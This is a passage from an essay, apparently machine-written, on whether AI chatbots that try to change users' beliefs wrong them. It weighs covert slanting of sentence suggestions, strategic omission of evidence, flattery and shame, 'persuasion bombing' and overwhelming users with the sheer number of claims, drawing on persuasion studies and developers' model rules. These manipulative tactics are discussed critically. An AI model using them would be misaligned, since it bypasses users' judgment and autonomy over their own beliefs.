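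Open argument (A) does well, because the conspiracy dialogues still worked when people knew the AI's aim. Ana might resent being corrected, but the criterion has to concern resentment of the method. Otherwise, a fair argument would count as manipulation whenever the person who lost it resented losing.

Sentence completion (C) is a harder case. The failed warnings suggest that it would still work after disclosure, so it passes in that respect. But an influence can survive disclosure because the person examines it and finds it sound, or because knowing about it doesn't help her resist. The pill (E) would survive disclosure too. This is also a problem for Susser and colleagues, who hold that people can take account of an influence once they recognise it.

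It is harder to say whether Ana would resent it. When Jakesch and colleagues later explained their experiment to the participants, 839 people sent comments, which the researchers describe as exceptionally positive. But a university had nudged those people's opinion of social media only briefly, and for research. Ana could reasonably take it much worse if she learned that the maker of her word processor had chosen one of her beliefs to get rid of.

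Of the two methods in D, flattery would probably lose most of its force if the chatbot told Ana it was praising her intelligence to change her mind. Shame can work even when she knows the chatbot is using it, so her resentment is the only thing that counts against it.

The disclosure criterion is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor definition. A better test would be whether Ana can decide how much weight to give the influence once she knows about it. When the chatbot argues openly, she can check the sources and discount its claims if she distrusts it. The people warned about the writing assistant apparently could not do anything similar.

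### The developers' rules

Anthropic has adopted something close to the disclosure criterion for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, the company's January 2026 document on how Claude should behave, asks Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and accepts that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

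OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency as well as honesty and transparency. In an earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use and customise the tool. This autonomy is mostly freedom in using a product, and a person can have it while the product shapes her beliefs.

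Other OpenAI wording applies more directly to Ana's case. OpenAI's February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the company's aims. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* explains that the rules at the time also barred developers from presenting an AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to never using system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products.

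A designer could argue that slanting suggestions towards the view that the Moon landings happened compromises nobody's objectivity, because that view is objectively correct. Sentence completion (C) would still break the rule against secret agendas. If the designer announced the slant, that rule would no longer apply, although the suggestions might persuade users just as well. Anthropic's rule against bypassing rational agency could still apply, because it concerns how the influence works as well as whether it is secret.

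Users can hardly check whether companies keep to such rules. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major providers can see very little of how those companies choose and change their models' settings. Velez and colleagues are more hopeful, because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could send it the same prompts over time and look for changes. Such an audit could also detect a slant towards the truth, but the auditors would still have to work out whether someone was trying to steer users or the model had become more accurate.

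## Whether open and accurate persuasion can still wrong someone

Suppose a chatbot tries to convince Ana that astronauts landed on the Moon. Everything it tells her is true, and she knows that its designers want to change her mind. She might still object to what it left out, to anyone correcting her at all, to how much it argued, or to its effect on her judgment.

### What the chatbot leaves out

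The omission case (B) closely fits Breakey's description of rational manipulation, because the designers believe their conclusion and deliberately withhold the fact about the erased tapes for fear that it would mislead Ana. Breakey also requires that Ana have no compelling reason to expect them to withhold it.

The case may not meet that condition. Nobody expects a salesperson to recommend a rival's car, so a salesperson who doesn't mention it manipulates no one. The chatbot said at the start that it aimed to change Ana's mind, so its designers might claim that leaving out a fact wasn't manipulative either. But Breakey thinks manipulation is still possible where expectations are unclear, as they are here. Ana knows from the announcement which conclusion the chatbot argues for, but not that the designers removed a fact because they expected her to misread it. She may well expect a chatbot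 to behave more like a librarian than a salesperson.

Breakey's first ground for calling this wrong is consent. Ana agreed to an argument, presumably assuming that she would hear whatever she would consider relevant. The omission works only while she doesn't know about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", which is similar to the disclosure criterion. It also disrespects her epistemic autonomy, since the designers decide in advance that she would reason badly about the tapes and do the reasoning for her. The third ground is personal autonomy. Even someone who reasons much better than Ana has no authority over her thinking, so the omission could wrong her even if the designers were correct about how she would react.

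Ana's new belief is also fragile in practice, because if she later reads about the tapes, she will have no answer ready and a new reason to distrust the chatbot.

Breakey allows many omissions. A speaker with little time can lead with the strongest evidence, a scientist needn't bring up pseudoscience, and nobody has to mention what the listener already knows. Teachers can keep some misleading evidence from young children, and a rare emergency might justify keeping it from adults. But limited time no longer justifies omissions in a long conversation, and it is a particularly weak excuse for a chatbot that can write several hundred words in a second.

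Every speaker has to select what to say, and a chatbot that listed every anomaly hoax believers have ever found would bury the evidence. Ana therefore can't complain merely that it left something out, but she can complain about how the designers chose what to include. A reasonable standard is what she would want to know. Someone who suspects NASA of hiding things would want to know that it erased tapes, and a fair chatbot could tell her in two sentences, including the fact that broadcast-quality copies survived. The need to select doesn't justify the omission (B).

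Stephen John, a philosopher whose work Breakey discusses, would resist this standard. John argues that laypeople have a false picture of how science works, so openness about normal scientific practice can make them doubt things that are true. His example is "climategate", the controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails. He concludes that experts should communicate in whatever way serves laypeople's epistemic interests, even if this means hiding parts of the scientific process. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. Another objection is that John's argument is most plausible when there isn't time to explain a fact that would otherwise mislead people. A chatbot can keep explaining for as long as Ana likes, so its designers have less excuse for hiding such facts than a scientist at a press conference does.

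### Whether correcting her is an insult

Someone who tells Ana the whole story may still be wrong to correct her. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argues that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) sets out Tsai's main example. Claire has just been accepted to law schools and philosophy PhD programmes. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will weigh the choice properly. She has a month to decide, but that same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials to persuade her to choose law.

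Even if all of Peter's evidence is true, Tsai counts his behaviour as paternalistic because Peter acts out of distrust in Claire's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes before she has had a chance to do her own thinking.

Ana has already reached a view, so the chatbot has less deliberation to pre-empt, and her welfare hardly depends on what she thinks about the Moon landings. But Seana Shiffrin, whose work Galley builds on, argues that paternalism doesn't have to concern someone's welfare. It can also mean taking over something else that is properly theirs to control, and Ana's opinion of the landings is surely hers. Her complaint would be strongest if the chatbot raised the subject while she was asking for a recipe, and very weak if she had asked it whether the landings were real.

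Defenders of epistemic paternalism accept the label but deny that it is always a criticism. Breakey reports the views of two of them, Alvin Goldman and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who both discuss the rules that keep some evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct, from jurors. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that personal autonomy is no defence against such interference. He relies on Joseph Raz's claim that paternalism doesn't interfere with autonomy when it affects only things that everyone values purely as a means. Jurors want a true belief about the defendant for the sake of a just verdict, and drug researchers want true beliefs for the sake of safety.

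Breakey replies that what matters is how the person herself values the thing, and that people do value thinking matters through for themselves. Jurors and drug researchers also know about the rules and accept them. This seems right, and it makes the defence more useful for some beliefs than for others. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine probably cares far more about getting the right answer than about finding it herself. A true belief about the Moon brings Ana few practical benefits, and she may enjoy working out what NASA might be hiding.

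Galley instead replies that leaving people alone can be just as insulting. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who believes the government has falsified vaccine science. He has the relevant evidence but says nothing because he decides she is incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that this silence is paternalistic because David treats Rebecca as a thing to be managed, when he should assume she has made an error she could correct. Silence for other reasons is fine, for example if the diner is busy or David doesn't know the evidence well.

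On this view, a chatbot that humoured Ana because its designers thought hoax believers couldn't be reasoned with would be more condescending than one that argued with her. The same reasoning counts against the omission (B), where the designers avoid arguing about one fact because they don't trust her with it.

Galley also thinks that Tsai's conditions come in degrees. Every attempt to persuade involves some distrust, since there is no point in correcting someone whose reasoning you trust completely. Much of what is wrong with Peter is that he won't let Claire persuade him. Galley borrows the term "rationality respect" from Colin Marshall, who takes it to include offering reasons, pointing out errors and being open to learning from the other person. A persuader who only offers reasons has what Galley calls an "authoritative air".

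A sincere invitation to argue back affects whether open and accurate persuasion wrongs someone. The debunking dialogues partly offered this, because each one began with the participant's own evidence. But the AI's instructions fixed its conclusion in advance, so no participant could have won the argument, even those who named conspiracies that really happened. Challenging a chatbot can also prompt more persuasion. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 on a business problem, and calls the model's response to their challenges "persuasion bombing".

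The invitation is sincere only if something Ana could say would change what the chatbot says next. Its designers needn't make it pretend to be undecided about Apollo, since an astronomer wouldn't pretend that either. But it should be able to concede that NASA erased the tapes, drop an argument she has refuted, and tell her what evidence would count against the landings.

### More than she can weigh

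Inviting people to argue back is of little use if they can't keep up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to use, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

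The debaters shifted attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The researchers then showed returning debaters how the AI had been instructed and what it would have said at any moment in their own conversations. After this coaching, the AI was still ahead by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, how far attitudes moved correlated closely with the average number of claims, and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

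These experiments did not test open and accurate persuasion. The topics were policies, the accuracy of the claims varied widely between models, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. But if AI's advantage comes from the quantity of claims it makes, an AI that makes only true claims could have it too.

Whether this is a problem depends on why a larger number of arguments is more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell which of several explanations is correct. Perhaps each claim adds a little support, or a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that the person finds convincing. In both cases Ana would be responding to reasons. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That rule makes some sense when arguments are hard to come by, since a person with forty good points has usually done some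 work, but it is a poor way to judge a language model, which can produce forty points for almost anything.

Giving Ana more true information stops being an appeal to her judgment when the amount persuades her rather than the content. A lawyer who delivers forty boxes of genuine documents on the eve of a trial has hidden nothing, yet the other side can fairly complain. One test is whether the few claims Ana considered would have persuaded her as much without the rest. If so, the extra claims did no harm. If not, the chatbot has moved her further than her own judgment would have, even though she could in principle have checked every claim.

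People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, though a language model wrote every reply. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought AI had either a fixed position or no real opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

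This suggests that telling Ana she is talking to an AI could make her less guarded, which is awkward for anyone who relies on disclosure. But the effect may not extend to her case. In the conspiracy dialogues, belief fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and a belief that someone has defended for years is very different from a preference about exercise. Arguing less could also be an improvement, if people are listening instead of defending themselves. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, which they considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Ana's chatbot is built to persuade her, so its designers need to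 disclose that as well as the fact that it is an AI.

Designers can deal with the problem of quantity and still let the AI argue by making its answers shorter and slower. The restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study still shifted attitudes by nearly 10 points, about as much as the coached debaters. But the restriction led participants to rate its arguments as weaker and feel they had learned less. It also changed length and speed together, so the study doesn't show which matters more. Short answers again provide an excuse for leaving out evidence, but the chatbot could offer to go through the evidence against its own case next and let Ana decide whether to hear it.

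### Being wrong, and getting out of practice

Everything so far has assumed that the designers are right. Breakey points out that a persuader needs only to *believe* a conclusion to feel justified in managing what someone else hears. People also tend to overrate their own rationality, so those most eager to correct others will often be overconfident. Apollo is an easy case, but designers who were wrong about a diet or a medicine would feel just as justified.

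Scale makes such errors worse. A doctor with a mistaken belief misleads some patients, and the next doctor may notice the mistake, but a popular chatbot can repeat one mistake to millions of people. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that science corrects itself partly because no central agency decides what scientists say. Researchers who set their own agendas check one another. If people approach most questions through AI systems with the same built-in picture of the world, they have fewer chances to find out that the picture is wrong.

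A defender can reply that open argument guards against the persuader's mistakes better than other forms of persuasion, because it states the reasons and so lets someone find the flaw. The pill (E) never does this. Saying nothing isn't safe either, because other people will go on persuading Ana. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest comparing AI with the persuasion it replaces, much of which is already selective or misleading. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, adds that people will trust models less if made-up facts corrupt the models.

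Correcting a persuader's errors depends on someone noticing them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. If users can't detect the errors, correction depends on how good the available fact-checkers and rival systems are.

Ana might also get worse at judging things for herself. Breakey uses David Godden's distinction between a person's epistemic situation, which improves when she gains a true belief, and her epistemic agency, which may not. If the chatbot corrects her about Apollo without addressing what made the hoax convincing, she may believe the next hoax just as easily.

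Debunking dialogues could help here if they taught people to reason better, but the experiments mostly measure how far belief falls. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell even in unrelated conspiracies, but people can come to doubt all conspiracy theories, including the true ones, without getting better at telling which are true. The attitude changes can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

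Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise the field for defining success as short-term attitude change. "Short-term" is a little unfair, since some studies follow up after months, but they are right on their main point, that researchers rarely record whether people verify an AI's claims, evaluate them critically or simply defer. They recommend watching what people look up and interviewing them afterwards. Researchers could go further and test discernment directly. Months after a dialogue, they could give people a mixture of new true and false claims, with no AI to help, and see whether they sorted them better than a control group who had chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

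Wardle and colleagues also read the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues and paid attention to the people who resisted. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Others said that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations might strengthen the original belief or leave people more suspicious of AI in general. Either effect would make the next correction harder, and an average fall in belief can conceal it.

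Koralus wants AI to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student faces the important questions and doesn't try to win the student over to a particular answer. He argues that a question, wherever it comes from, can lead you to change your view by your own standards. Suppose Ana's evidence is that no stars appear in the Apollo photographs. The chatbot could ask whether stars show up when she photographs a floodlit street at night. If she realises that a camera set for a bright scene misses faint lights, she has worked out the answer herself and can use it again. By Koralus's standard, the exchange succeeds if her judgment would stay the same after she considered a suitable range of further questions.

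This would give Ana more practice than a list of 37 claims, and humans might do it better than current models. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that an AI wrote eight sentences for every two from human persuaders, but that the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

But asking questions doesn't guarantee respect. Wardle and colleagues found that the debunking chatbot often used open-ended questions and reflective listening while arguing for the conclusion it was instructed to promote. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and that a tutor's own view influences which questions come up. He also thinks a tutor and student can both do well and still disagree at the end. That outcome is easier to accept in philosophy than on a factual matter such as whether twelve people have walked on the Moon.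 Ana may not know the relevant facts, and questions can't draw out what she doesn't know. The debunking effect also disappeared when researchers told the AI to persuade without counterevidence. So a chatbot on Koralus's model would probably still have to supply evidence, which someone would have to choose.
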